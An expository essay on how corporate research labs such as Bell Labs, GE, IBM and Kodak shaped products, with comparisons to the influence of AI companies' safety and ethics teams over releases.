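# Corporate research groups and their influence on products, from Bell Labs to AI safety teams

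## What a corporate research group is and how its influence can be judged

A corporate research group is a team of scientists or engineers that a company employs to produce knowledge rather than run a product line. The best-known examples are central laboratories, which belong to the company as a whole: Bell Labs at the American telephone company AT&T, the General Electric Research Laboratory, and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. In *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms RD Productivity*, Knott and Vinokurova (2021) use a definition from the early 1980s, under which top management funds and guides a central laboratory and gives it risky projects with long lead times. The company's divisions each make and sell a product line and are responsible for its profit. Managers and scholars still disagree about how much the laboratories change what the divisions sell. A similar question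 now applies to the safety teams of AI companies, which work to find and reduce harms from their companies' models and products.

American companies came to research late. In the 1870s and 1880s, the large railroad and telegraph firms bought their inventions from outsiders and kept laboratories mainly to test materials and judge what they were buying. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) quotes T. D. Lockwood, head of the American Bell Telephone Company's patent department, who in 1885 was "fully convinced" that employing professional inventors would never pay. By the late 1960s, Bell Labs employed about 15,000 people, including some 1,200 with doctorates. Companies later pulled back, and research, as distinct from development, fell from about 30 percent of American business R&D in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015. In 2016 DuPont closed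 its central laboratory, which in the 1960s had published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined.

### Why a company pays for research that no division ordered

A division head is responsible for this year's profit, so research that might make money in ten years, possibly for another division, is a poor use of the division's budget. A company that wants such research usually has to fund it centrally. It is less obvious why a company would want it, since competitors can often use the discoveries too.

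Companies do research partly because, without scientists, they may be unable to use the inventions they buy. In the 1910s DuPont repeatedly failed to start making viscose rayon from British patents because it lacked people who could understand them. It eventually needed a joint venture with Courtauld, the British firm that had the know-how. American universities were not much help at the time. According to *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, which draws on company data from the 1920s and 1930s, large firms in concentrated industries took up research especially in the disciplines where those universities lagged. The economist Nathan Rosenberg gave other reasons in a 1990 article, which AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarizes. A firm may have to take part in a research community to keep up with it. Good science can persuade a government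 buyer that the firm is competent. And some basic discoveries are accidents, made by people trying to solve a practical problem.

Whether research spending pays off depends a good deal on who uses the results. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) found that firms do more research when their own inventions draw on it and less when their rivals' inventions do. *Back to Basics*, which covers 4,736 firms from 1980 to 2006, reports a similar link between internal use and investment, and suggests that corporate scientists have to show their work is useful to keep their funding. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if well-run companies were better at both funding research and using it.

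Research takes a long time and has few milestones that a non-expert can judge, so it survives inside a company only if something protects it from the divisions' short-term targets. But researchers who are protected too much lose touch with the business.

### Central, divisional and mixed arrangements

Companies can put research in a central laboratory, inside the divisions, or in both. Around 2010, several R&D managers compared these options in the *Community Forum* of the Innovation Research Interchange, an industry association. They drew on experience and gave no performance data, but their lists of pros and cons are surprisingly similar.

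A central laboratory can build up scarce skills once and lend them to every division. It can also take on work that spans several divisions or will take a decade. However, its budget is a single visible number, which makes it a target when the company needs large savings, as Dan Abramowicz of the packaging company Crown Holdings pointed out. The other common complaint is that the laboratory is an "ivory tower", where people work on problems that only they consider relevant.

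Researchers who work inside a division, rather than in a central laboratory, meet customers, learn the business and work on things somebody wants. They also tend to work on whatever the latest complaint is about, and several divisions may each pay for the same expertise. Dave Kashdan, a retired member of the association, described a slower kind of damage, in which divisional groups use up the company's stock of novel ideas, its "seed corn", while looking extraordinarily productive. If he is right, a company that has just broken up its central laboratory will see good results for a few years, whatever the long-run effect.

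The mixed arrangement usually gives long-range work to the center and product development to the divisions. At the lighting company OSRAM Sylvania, the central group developed some technologies until about two years before they went on the market, then handed them over. The pseudonymous company that Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022) studied had a similar split for many years, with one exploratory laboratory and a development unit in each business. With this split, both groups may do the same work, or neither may do it. Kashdan's remedy was to move researchers between center and division every three or four years, so that they always had new contacts on one side and old ones on the other.

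Few companies settle on one arrangement for good. Procter & Gamble went from central to fully divisional research in 2000 and later to a mixture, with about 60 percent of research in the businesses. Anderson and Butler (2008), in *History of Physicists in Industry*, interviewed physicists and research managers at 15 large American companies and found no agreement on the best arrangement. People did not always agree on why their own company had changed. Texas Instruments gave up its central laboratory in 1997. Some staff said that Wall Street no longer expected large companies to have one, while others said that the laboratory had mostly served the defense division, which the company had just sold.

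### Four features that decide what happens to a result

A research group's label on the organization chart leaves out much of what matters about the group. Suppose, for example, that a company makes hospital equipment and has a pump division, a bed division and a central laboratory. A physicist in the laboratory has built an ultrasonic sensor that detects air bubbles in a drip line better than the sensor in the company's current infusion pump.

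Judging a corporate research group's influence starts with its reporting line, the chain of managers who set its goals, pay and promotions. If the line runs through the laboratory director to the chief executive, a researcher at a pump company can spend two years on a new sensor while the pump division is asking for a cheaper casing. If it runs to the head of pumps, she will probably be working on the casing. The reporting line also affects whether she reports problems. It is hard for her to tell the head of pumps that a pump is not ready if he sets her bonus and has promised delivery in March. For that reason, some companies have their control functions report to someone who is not responsible for the product's deadline or revenue.

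A company can fund central research through a corporate levy, which charges every division a share of its revenue. At one percent, a pump division with sales of $300 million would pay $3 million a year whether or not it wanted a new sensor. General Electric had a levy of this kind until the 1980s. Under contract funding, the division keeps the $3 million and the laboratory has to earn it. The head of pumps then chooses the work, and may well choose work on the pump casing over a new sensor. Anderson and Butler found both systems, along with laboratories that the head office paid for directly from its own budget. They report that laboratories with central money seldom dealt with production problems or small improvements, while contract funding pushed research toward immediate product needs and sometimes plain "fire fighting".

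If the sensor works, somebody still has to get it into the pump. Moving a research result into a product is called transfer. The physicist could write a report and send it to the pump engineers, which several of Anderson and Butler's interviewees described as tossing results over the wall. A Kodak manager recalled that when researchers there told people about an invention, "they would say that was nice." A report also leaves out much of what the physicist knows, such as how tightly the sensor has to grip the tube, so transfer generally works better if she goes with the sensor, perhaps for a year or so. A company can also move the whole group into the product organization, which is called absorption. Kodak began assigning parts of its central laboratory to business units in 1986. By 1992 all of its research reported to them, and by 2003 some of the researchers there doubted that Kodak still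 did research at all.

Suppose a company's laboratory discovers, six weeks before a pump's launch, that the sensor misses small bubbles when the fluid is cold. If the laboratory has the formal power to stop or delay the release, it holds a launch veto, but if it can only write to the head of pumps, it has a right to advise. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), an essay on the control of advanced AI, insists on this distinction and adds that a power to stop which nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact." Its example of a real veto is the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to halt the factory without being punished. Under Amazon's safety framework for its AI models, in the passage quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the team that tests a model for dangerous capabilities reports its findings to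 senior leadership, which makes the go/no-go decision. This arrangement may work perfectly well, but it gives the testers a right to advise rather than a veto.

### Supplying, changing and stopping

People who call a research group "influential" can mean different things, and a group can be good at one kind of influence but very bad at others. In the example, the laboratory supplied a technology when the pump division adopted its sensor. If the engineers respond to the cold-fluid problem by adding a temperature correction, the laboratory has changed the product's design. If the launch slips from March to June, the laboratory has delayed a release.

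*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of the gap. It draws on interviews conducted in 2023 with 26 people working on AI ethics at eight technology companies, who had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. One team successfully got a fairness metric built into the company's system for testing product changes, but found it harder to get people to act on it. A scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure was brought in three months before a major launch and told "Do your best," but also that the findings would make no difference.

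Other ethics staff had more success. Some companies required essential fixes before release but let slower ones wait for later versions, so ethics staff could bargain over which fixes had to come first. This bargaining is a form of influence on design that people outside the company would not see. The sample is small and the interviewees chose to take part, so the study cannot show how common either experience is. It does show that a company can adopt a team's tools and still reject its advice about the product.

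Like a research laboratory, a safety team produces knowledge, usually owns no product and depends on other people to act on its findings. Some safety teams also supply product groups with things they want, such as filters for harmful content, as laboratories do. Unlike a laboratory's findings, however, a safety team's are often a reason to delay a product, change it or not release it.

### Why influence is hard to measure

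The obvious way to judge a research group's influence is to trace a successful product back to the research behind it. The US Department of Defense tried this on a large scale in the 1960s. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a report by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of specialists analyzed 20 weapon systems and other major equipment, looked for technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked, and traced each novelty to the work that had produced it. The teams had about three months per system and found 710 "events", each a new idea together with the first work to test it.

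In *Project Hindsight*, published in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson reported that better performance came largely from the combined effect of many innovations rather than from a few great inventions. If that also holds for commercial products, asking which laboratory "gave" the company a product is often the wrong question, because many groups can each truthfully say that the product would have been worse without them.

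Project Hindsight also found that 61 percent of the events had a specific system requirement as their objective, which seemed to count against undirected research. A rival study called TRACES classed about 70 percent of the events it traced as undirected research, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019). Much of the disagreement may be due to how far back each study looked. In TRACES, 70 percent of the undirected events had already happened twenty years before the innovation, compared with 38 percent of the mission-oriented ones. A study that looked back only twenty years would therefore catch 62 percent of the mission-oriented events and 30 percent of the undirected ones. Hindsight counted only contributions made after the Second World War, so it could look back only about twenty years.

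Counting events is also a problem because they were not equally important. The transistor was one of the few events that Hindsight attributed to basic science, yet the method gave it the same weight as any other. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine considers this a fair complaint, although the Hindsight report did acknowledge that some events mattered more. The Department of Defense's own teams did the counting, and they attributed 95 percent of the knowledge the department used to work it had supported. The department had paid for roughly $10 billion of the relevant science and technology, and industry and other agencies for about $6 billion.

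Tracing influence back from products works even less well for groups that give advice, because the method starts from things that somebody built. A warning that managers ignored leaves no component to find, and the only result of one they heeded may be a product that never went wrong. Paper records would help, but Anderson and Butler found that records of industrial research are often scattered or lost. The standards that American law has set since 2002 for public companies' financial records do not cover records of how research was done. Large patent studies can compare many firms at once, but they too start from work that produced a patent.

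The usual alternative is to ask the advisers. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies of people who do this work. Of these, 106 relied mainly on interviews, while only three reported observing people at work and two ran controlled experiments. The advisers may not know what influence they had. Many of the advisers Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could describe their measurements in detail but knew little about what the product team eventually decided, or why. Even when a product did change, they found it hard to say what harm the change had prevented.

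Rosenbacke and colleagues propose counting how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, which they consider more informative than the number of launches stopped. The measure is sensible, but it requires the company to write down the challenge before it makes the decision, and no data support the proposal yet.

Even a perfect count would not show whether the group was right. The laboratory in the pump example would score highly on influence even if it held up the launch for three months over a fault in its own test rig. In their 2019 history, Arora and colleagues recount a similar case at the drug company Merck in the 1970s. Many of Merck's researchers had high hopes for halofenate, a cholesterol drug already in clinical trials. Roy Vagelos, the new head of the laboratories, was concerned that its side effects were poorly understood and that there was no sign it blocked the enzymes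 that make cholesterol. He gave priority instead to a recently hired group working on one of those enzymes, and their work led to lovastatin, which reached the market in 1987. If halofenate's supporters had had more influence, Merck might well have ended up with the worse drug.

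## General Electric and IBM: who pays for research and what they get

Products are a poor guide to a laboratory's influence, so it helps to ask people who worked under more than one funding rule. Anderson and Butler did this for the American Institute of Physics between 2003 and 2007. They listed the 27 high-technology companies that employed most of the physicists in American industry and picked 15, including General Electric (GE), IBM, Kodak, Xerox and Bell Labs. At each one they interviewed at least two research managers and three senior physicists, along with librarians and archivists. They interviewed more than 130 people in total, according to their summary of the study, *Industrial R&D in transition* (2009).

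Anderson and Butler deliberately chose more firms with central laboratories than a random sample would have included. They spoke to people who still worked there, so they mostly missed those who had quit in disgust or lost their jobs in layoffs. Half of the physicists had finished their doctorates by 1978, so many were describing the old arrangements from memory, about 20 years later.

At all 15 companies, interviewees described a move toward product development, shorter projects and more control by the business side. Anderson and Butler call the traditional central laboratory an "endangered species". Honeywell, for example, put its laboratories under its divisions in the late 1990s. Some companies later partly reversed this move. Corning's chief executive, for example, returned control of research spending from the divisions to the head office. Four companies still let researchers spend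 10 or 15 percent of their time on projects of their own choosing, although researchers at one of them, Agilent, said that other work often took up some of that time.

### General Electric under the levy

GE opened its central laboratory in 1900, and from 1946 it funded the laboratory by charging every division a levy. This "assessed" money grew to 75 to 80 percent of the laboratory's funding, and the director and his staff divided it as they saw fit. Most of it went to fields roughly related to GE's businesses. A small share went to particular businesses that needed help, and another small share went to long-range work unrelated to any GE business.

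Researchers had a lot of freedom, within limits. One who joined in the 1960s said that nobody could have gone to Hawaii to study whales, but that his first manager had worked at the laboratory for thirty years without ever visiting a business. The laboratory passed its results to a division, which might or might not find a use for them.

Anderson and Butler conclude that the laboratory's output was "as often as not" irrelevant to the divisions' needs. This is an impression from interviews, since they did not count the products that came out of the laboratory. A laboratory with half its work relevant to the business was also doing fairly well by Bill Hewlett's standard. According to one interviewee, the Hewlett-Packard co-founder used to say that if more than 30 percent of research led to successful products, the researchers were not asking hard enough questions.

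Jack Welch became chief executive in 1981 and set out to make GE more competitive. By 1986 many divisions were arguing that the laboratory did nothing for them while the levy reduced their profits, even though GE was making plenty of money at the time.

### A division manager's arithmetic

Suppose the pump division from the earlier example earns $30 million a year before its $3 million levy and $27 million after it. If the head of pumps gets the levy abolished, she raises her profit by 11 percent without selling another pump, however good or bad the laboratory is.

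Now suppose the company abolishes the levy but tells her to spend the $3 million on research of her choice. She expects to change jobs in three years. She can pay for research on a cheaper pump casing, which will save $2 million a year for the next three years. Or she can pay for research on the new sensor, which has a one in four chance of working. If it works, it will earn the company $20 million a year for five years, starting in year eight, and half of that will go to the bed division.

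| | Casing | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost now | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expected return to the company | $6 million, in years 1–3 | $25 million, in years 8–12 |
| Net result during the manager's three years | +$3 million | −$3 million |
| Net value today to the whole company | +$2.0 million | +$6.7 million |
| Net value today to the pump division | +$2.0 million | +$1.9 million |

The last two rows discount future money at 10 percent a year. The company would do better with the sensor, but the manager will choose the casing because the sensor brings her only costs while she is in the job. Keeping her there longer would not solve the problem. Even a perfectly patient head of pumps would narrowly prefer the casing, since half the sensor's profit belongs to somebody else.

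This is the case for a levy, but it depends on the laboratory choosing projects well. If the sensor's real chance of success is one in ten, its value to the company falls to about $0.9 million and the casing is the better project for everyone. A laboratory director who likes sensors has little reason to find out the real odds when the laboratory's money arrives every year regardless.

### Robb's change and Immelt's partial reversal

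Walter Robb took over GE's central research in 1986. According to Dickinson, in *GE's Walter Robb*, he had spent 11 years at the company as a research scientist and then 18 running a series of its businesses, building its CT scanner business from nothing to $400 million a year. He now had 2,000 staff and about a tenth of GE's $1.2 billion R&D budget. He feared that the divisions would persuade the company to close the laboratory, so he gave them most of what they wanted.

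Under Robb's rule, the head office paid about 25 percent of the laboratory's costs, which covered only overhead such as site maintenance. Researchers had to get all their research money from the divisions. The divisions could not cut their contribution to zero but could decide what it paid for. This is the second situation in the pump example, where the manager has to spend the $3 million and picks the casing.

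GE's researchers described much the same result. John Schenk, who worked there through the change, told Anderson and Butler that the money now came from people lower down in the businesses, who had smaller budgets and shorter-term goals. He and his colleagues spent more time preparing and presenting plans. They also learned what each business had to finish before it could finish anything else, because the business had money for that work. The researcher whose first manager had never visited a business said that people now went twice a week. The laboratory came to know its customers but lost much of the long-range work that no single customer wanted.

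Jeffrey Immelt, who succeeded Welch in 2001, thought the laboratory was doing "too much short-term stuff". The head office began to choose some longer-range projects and pay for them itself. In 2003 one manager estimated that the divisions supplied 50 to 60 percent of the funding and the head office and the government supplied the rest, although some researchers still got all their funding from the divisions. By 2004 GE did not expect many of the projects at its New York laboratory to reach the market before the end of the decade.

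Immelt's first research director, Scott Donnelly, tried to keep the divisions involved by inviting their chief executives to a strategy meeting every quarter. But one researcher had already noticed a drawback of the longer projects: "I don't know the business as well as I did."

### IBM before and after the crisis

IBM opened its first full research laboratory in 1945 and later modeled its research division on Bell Labs. MIT Technology Review's *Old Dogs Can Learn New Tricks* describes the division around 1990 as a university inside a company. It had departments of physics and mathematics, reported to the chief executive separately from the businesses, and was funded by what was in effect a tax on them. Researchers often declined to help turn discoveries into products because they would publish less if they did. Companies such as Sun and Oracle at first made more money than IBM from two of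 the researchers' best ideas, a simpler processor design called RISC and the relational database.

For years, IBM's divisions paid for some of the company's research through joint programs. Frederich and Andrews, in *Innovation*, trace these programs to the 1970s, when the divisions grew tired of contributing to research that brought them no immediate benefit. IBM Research matched every dollar that a division put into its joint program. Division employees came to work in the laboratories and sometimes ran projects there, while researchers moved their offices to factories and development sites. A researcher who had worked on a product might have to go and fix its faults.

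The matching money gave divisions a reason to use the laboratory, but no reason to wait for long-range results. Even at half price, the head of pumps would make $4.5 million on the casing during her three years and lose $1.5 million on the sensor. IBM's long-range work therefore depended on the part of the research budget that the divisions did not control.

Because IBM's researchers worked closely with the product divisions, they also shared in the divisions' mistakes. In the 1980s IBM stayed committed to mainframes, its large central computers, and to the fast but power-hungry bipolar transistors inside them. Research ran joint programs with the divisions on bipolar chips and their packaging. Meanwhile, customers were moving to smaller machines, which suited low-power CMOS chips. The American Institute of Physics' *IBM Cuts Research in Physical Sciences at Yorktown Heights and Almaden*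 (1993) reports that some observers believed this commitment made IBM late with CMOS processors and helped it lose its lead in RISC processors.

A more independent laboratory might have warned IBM sooner. James McGroddy, the research director, insisted that his division had argued against the rest of IBM on several technologies, including RISC, and had eventually changed the company's course. He was defending his own record, but may have been right in some cases.

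In 1992 IBM reported what was then the largest loss in American corporate history. Over the next two years McGroddy cut the research budget by 22 percent. In 1993 IBM planned to reduce the number of physicists doing physics from about 330 to perhaps 220. McGroddy also capped research unconnected to IBM's products at 3 percent of research spending.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Into the Big Blue Yonder*, IBM's new chief executive, Lou Gerstner, considered breaking up the research division and giving the pieces to the business groups. When Gerstner asked executives for reports, McGroddy had already prepared one on what Research had contributed to the company, and he was the first to hand his in. Gerstner later said that this first impression had persuaded him to keep the division together.

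To stay at IBM, researchers needed what one manager called a "story", an account of how their work might someday matter to the company's profits. The test was fairly loose, and Charles Bennett's work on quantum computing passed although any product was decades away. But some people had no story and had to leave. The same manager admitted that explaining what a promising recruit might do for IBM was partly "a game to be played". A rule like this makes researchers think about the business, but it also rewards those who are good at coming up with such accounts.

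IBM Research still reported more or less directly to the chief executive's office rather than to the divisions, and negotiated its budget with headquarters, according to Jasinski's *Assessing the Value of Research at IBM* (1998). Every year, the divisions it worked with filled in a survey about its performance. Their answers, together with patents, scientific awards and other measures, helped set the bonus of everyone in Research, but did not directly decide the next year's budget. Some research managers also served as the contact for a particular division, and had to find someone in the laboratories who could answer its questions.

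By the end of the decade Research had about 3,000 employees again and a larger budget than before the crisis. Its director, Paul Horn, estimated that its technologies brought in as much as $25 billion a year, almost a third of IBM's revenue. He had an incentive to estimate high, and most of those products also depended on other groups. The loss in physics was easier to see. Cherry Murray, who ran physical sciences at Bell Labs, said IBM had lost half its physics researchers and that "what you had is gone." John Armstrong, IBM's former head of science and technology, replied that less science might be enough, and that nobody scorned Intel for never having done much of it.

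### Copper wiring, 1989 to 1998

For decades, the fine metal wires that connect a chip's transistors were made of aluminum. Copper has about 40 percent less resistance, but its atoms leak into the silicon and can ruin the chip. Andricacos describes in *Copper On-Chip Interconnections* how he and his colleagues at IBM worked out how to deposit copper. Around the end of 1989 they began to electroplate it into tiny grooves on the chip, and found that with the right additives the copper filled the grooves from the bottom up without leaving gaps. In 1991 IBM adopted the method for a bipolar chip that was already in its product plans.

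Then IBM began to abandon bipolar chips, the product the copper technology was meant for. The researchers had also paired copper with a new insulator that turned out to be too soft for manufacturing. Andricacos writes that the technology came close to "extinction" in 1993 and 1994. The team saved it by returning to the ordinary insulator, silicon dioxide, and adapting the process to CMOS. Around the same time, IBM moved the project from research to development.

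The researchers still needed the factory's agreement. IBM's *Copper interconnects*, a company history, recounts that managers at the chip plant in Burlington, Vermont, gave research manager John Heidenreich a list of nine obstacles. His team had six weeks to show that it could overcome them. IBM announced the copper chips in September 1997 and began volume production at Burlington in 1998. *Plasma Processes for Copper Dual Damascene Interconnect in Advanced CMOS Technologies* (Heidenreich, Edelstein and colleagues, 1998) presents some of the manufacturing methods. Its authors came from IBM's research laboratory, semiconductor development center and chip business, so the three groups evidently worked together on how to make the wires.

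Neither history calls copper a joint program, but IBM first planned to use it on a bipolar chip, and bipolar chips were one of the areas where Research and the divisions ran joint programs. The planned chip gave the researchers a product for their method in 1991, but the plan ended two years later, which left them without one and nearly ended the copper work. Copper took more than eight years to go from the first plated wafers to volume production, about as long as the wait for the sensor in the pump example.

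Another IBM success owed even less to the official system. In the same period, the company dropped its research on chips made with silicon and germanium. Bernard Meyerson and a few sympathetic managers continued the work with borrowed equipment, and by 1999 IBM expected the technology to reach $1 billion in sales in 2001. MIT Technology Review presents Meyerson as a model of the new, business-minded researcher, but he succeeded by ignoring a business decision. People rarely write about secret projects that fail, so it is hard to know how often ignoring such decisions is a good idea.

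### Kodak: research under the business units

Kodak went further than GE or IBM by changing who its researchers reported to as well as how they were funded. In the early 1980s its laboratories could largely decide how to spend their corporate funding, and a colleague called some of its chemists "pretty far out". When other scientists reported cold fusion in 1989, people at Kodak tried to build the apparatus. By 1992 Kodak had finished moving its laboratories into the business units, which ended most of that freedom.

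When Anderson and Butler visited in 2003, many of the researchers still worked in the old research center, but the business units ran the laboratories there and paid for 90 percent of the research. The head office paid for the other 10 percent, and even that had to be "quite relevant" to a business unit. Researchers no longer had to hand over their results without working with the people who would use them, as they had in 1982. But they told Anderson and Butler that nobody would now join Kodak for its research program.

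Under Robb's rule, a GE researcher could take a project that one division had rejected to another. At Kodak, the researcher's own boss reported to the business unit that had rejected the project. This probably explains why Kodak's researchers, rather than GE's, wondered whether they still did research at all. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012, after digital cameras had wiped out most of the market for film. Keeping a strong central laboratory might not have saved the company, because it would still have had to sell something that replaced its own most profitable product.

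### The funding rule or the crisis

GE provides the best evidence that a funding rule matters by itself. The company was prosperous in the 1980s, and Robb changed the source of the laboratory's money without reducing the amount, yet projects became shorter. Within about two years of Immelt partly reversing the rule, some of the same researchers reported longer projects and less contact with the businesses. The rule's effect is hard to isolate, though, because chief executives change many things at once. Welch was putting pressure on the whole company when the levy ended, and Immelt gave the laboratory money for longer-term work and also told the businesses to ask for it.

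At IBM the financial crisis seems to have changed research more than division funding did. The divisions had been paying for part of the research for at least ten years, yet the laboratories still employed people whose work had nothing to do with a product. The 3 percent limit, the demand for stories and the loss of so many physicists all came with the financial losses. However, IBM's matching rule had always been much weaker than Robb's, since it left researchers with a large budget that no division controlled.

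The wider business climate must also explain some of the change, since companies with very different funding rules all moved in the same direction. Interviewees at Kodak, Xerox and Bell Labs blamed the loss of a monopoly or near-monopoly, while those at Lockheed, the aerospace company, blamed less competition. One research fellow there recalled about fifty aerospace companies in the mid-1980s, when a new idea could win a government contract. After a wave of mergers, only two companies competed for each big contract, and spending profits on basic research no longer gave either an advantage.

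These explanations are compatible if companies fund research when they expect to profit from their own discoveries. A monopoly can expect this because it has no rivals to copy them, and one of fifty competitors can expect it if a small lead wins the next contract. Arora and colleagues found that firms do less research when their rivals use it, which supports this view. When a company stops expecting to profit, the funding rule affects how soon its researchers notice. A laboratory funded by a levy may carry on as before for years, whereas a researcher who has to sell every project to a division will probably find out at the next budget meeting.

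## Bell Labs: research inside a regulated monopoly and after it

From its founding in 1925 until 1984, Bell Labs was part of AT&T, which had few competitors. In 1956 AT&T's operating companies, which ran the telephone service, owned or controlled 98 percent of America's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of its local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). The operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company. Bell Labs, which AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned, developed that equipment.

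Telephone customers ultimately paid for the Labs' non-military work, because Western Electric sold mainly to the operating companies. Regulators limited AT&T's profit to a set return on its investment. A company regulated this way can usually pass approved costs on to its customers, so AT&T had less reason than most companies to cut research. The effect was much like that of GE's levy, except that the levy left GE's divisions with less money for competing with other firms, while the Bell operating companies had hardly any competitors.

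The Labs still had to ask for money. Mervin Kelly, who became director of research in 1936 and was president from 1951 to 1959, twice submitted his resignation because important work lacked funds, and both times he got the money. His former colleague Pierce (1975) recounts this in *Mervin Joe Kelly*.

### Kelly's design

Around 1960 Bell Labs employed about 11,000 people, a third of them scientists and engineers. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) reports that about 85 percent of these professionals developed specific devices and systems for the telephone network or the military. The research department had about 500 people, less than 5 percent of the staff. Its head reported directly to the president of the Labs, and much of his budget went to work with no specific practical objective.

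Kelly divided the technical work into research, "fundamental development" and specific development. Research had no schedule, and neither did fundamental development, the first attempts to turn a new discovery into a usable technology. Kelly thought industrial researchers needed as much freedom as they would have at a university, and managers who were research experts themselves. Specific development followed a detailed program in which engineers built a laboratory model, tested an improved version in the field, and then prepared a final design for Western Electric to manufacture.

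Kelly's third area, systems engineering, linked the other two and had about 10 percent of the scientific and technical staff. Systems engineers decided which new telephone systems the Labs should develop, what each should do and cost, and which broad technical plan to follow. Kelly drew most of them from research, development and telephone operations, so the group knew both what the researchers had discovered and how the network ran. Their studies led to a microwave radio system, television transmission over coaxial cable and a new telephone set.

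Kelly's example of good systems engineering was the Nike antiaircraft missile. The first study found that engineers already had the knowledge they needed, except in one area of radar. Bell Labs filled that gap through research before starting the full project. Kelly said that other large military projects had mixed research with development to save time and had lost time as a result. But he was praising his own method, and Pierce quotes no figures from him.

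In 1943 Kelly proposed branch laboratories, which Bell Labs later set up at Western Electric's factories for the last stage of development. Engineers there worked alongside the people who would manufacture their designs. In the pump example, the team finishing the sensor would work in the pump factory but still belong to the laboratory.

Pierce admired Kelly but thought this design depended heavily on good leaders. Under weaker ones, researchers could drift away from the company's purpose, and the rest of the company could ignore them. The systems engineers could also lose touch with current research and with the practical demands of running a network.

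### The transistor, from research to factory

Telephone networks need amplifiers because signals weaken as they travel. In the 1940s the amplifiers were vacuum tubes, which were bulky and used a lot of power. William Shockley, a physicist at Bell Labs, believed he could make an amplifier from a semiconductor, a material such as germanium or silicon that conducts electricity less well than a metal. In the summer of 1945 he persuaded Kelly and others to group the Labs' solid-state physicists in one department.

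The department's budget was about half a million dollars a year, enough for twenty to thirty scientists, and probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors. Nelson writes that managers liked the project because, besides leading to Shockley's amplifier, it might improve several other devices, such as rectifiers, which let current through in one direction only.

Shockley's first design, which used an external electric field to control the current in a semiconductor, failed because the effect was about a thousandth of what he had calculated. His colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons were getting trapped at the surface. In December 1947, during experiments that grew out of this idea, Bardeen and Walter Brattain placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal and found that current through one increased the current through the other. The device was the first transistor.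 While explaining how it worked, Shockley came up with a better design, the junction transistor, which the Labs could build reliably by 1951.

Kelly wanted the researchers to keep doing research, so he quickly set up a separate development group that worked closely with them. He staffed such groups partly with researchers who preferred engineering. Jack Morton, who headed the transistor group, had worked on vacuum tubes, according to Sparks's *Jack Andrew Morton*.

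Morton's group had to make transistors more reliable. Technicians built the first ones by hand, and their performance could change if someone slammed a door. The junction design also needed very pure and orderly crystals. Gordon Teal and J. B. Little developed a way to pull single crystals from molten germanium, and William Pfann invented a method of purifying them. According to Nelson, Bell Labs spent more on making transistors reliable and cheap than on the research that had produced them.

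By April 1952, a little over four years after Bardeen and Brattain's experiment, Western Electric had a transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Later work on silicon took place partly there and partly at the Labs' main site in Murray Hill, New Jersey. In an interview recorded by the Computer History Museum (2008), Michael Riordan offered a rough guess that about 90 percent of the silicon technology in 1960s microchips came from the Bell Labs group.

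Some researchers thought about manufacturing from the start. On March 17, 1955, Morris Tanenbaum tested a transistor made from silicon that his metallurgist colleagues had prepared. He wrote in his notebook that it "should be a cinch to make", as Gertner (2026) reports in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*. Tanenbaum later became an executive at Bell Labs, Western Electric and New Jersey Bell, one of the operating companies, and retired as AT&T's chief financial officer, according to Nokia's *In Memoriam*. Such a career was possible because AT&T owned the laboratory, the factory and the customer.

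### Licensing the transistor to everyone else

In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing them of monopolizing telephone equipment. While the case was open, AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices for the transistor. In 1952 they offered a standard license to any company for an advance payment of $25,000. More than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day course on making transistors, which included a visit to the Allentown factory.

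*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) adds that Bell's engineers had their own motive for licensing the transistor. Morton hoped to learn from the improvements that other companies would make. The licensees included Sony, then a struggling young firm, which used the transistor to make pocket radios.

Nagler and colleagues measured the effect of the licensing by comparing how often later patents cited Bell's transistor patents and similar patents owned by other companies. Citations to Bell's patents jumped after 1952. Companies that had attended the course increased their transistor work especially strongly relative to their usual patenting, but inventors who had not attended accounted for most of the total increase. A later cut in royalties made no further difference. Permission and teaching therefore seem to have mattered more than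 price, which fits the complaint of Anderson and Butler's interviewees that handing over a report without further contact is a poor way to transfer research.

People also took the technology with them when they left. Teal went to Texas Instruments in the early 1950s, and Shockley started his own semiconductor company in 1956. Bardeen, who was unhappy working with Shockley, went to the University of Illinois. PBS (1999) reports that Kelly had received warnings about Bardeen's frustration but never stepped in.

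AT&T settled the antitrust case in 1956, keeping Western Electric but agreeing to license 7,820 existing patents for free and stay out of every business except telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that other companies' inventions building on Bell's patents rose by 17 percent over the next five years, mostly because of small and young firms. They found no increase in telecommunications, where Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

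### Did the research change AT&T's business?

Bell Labs changed the telephone network. Before Kelly ran the research department, he led a group that extended the life of telephone amplifier tubes from 1,000 hours to 80,000. Under his later leadership, the Labs worked on nationwide dialing, microwave links, transoceanic cables and electronic switching, all of which Pierce counts as successes. The Labs also did humbler work, such as finding a covering for undersea cables that shipworms could not chew through.

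A research manager at Bell Labs told Anderson and Butler that, despite the laboratory's fame, its research had made only a "relatively minor" difference to AT&T's business.

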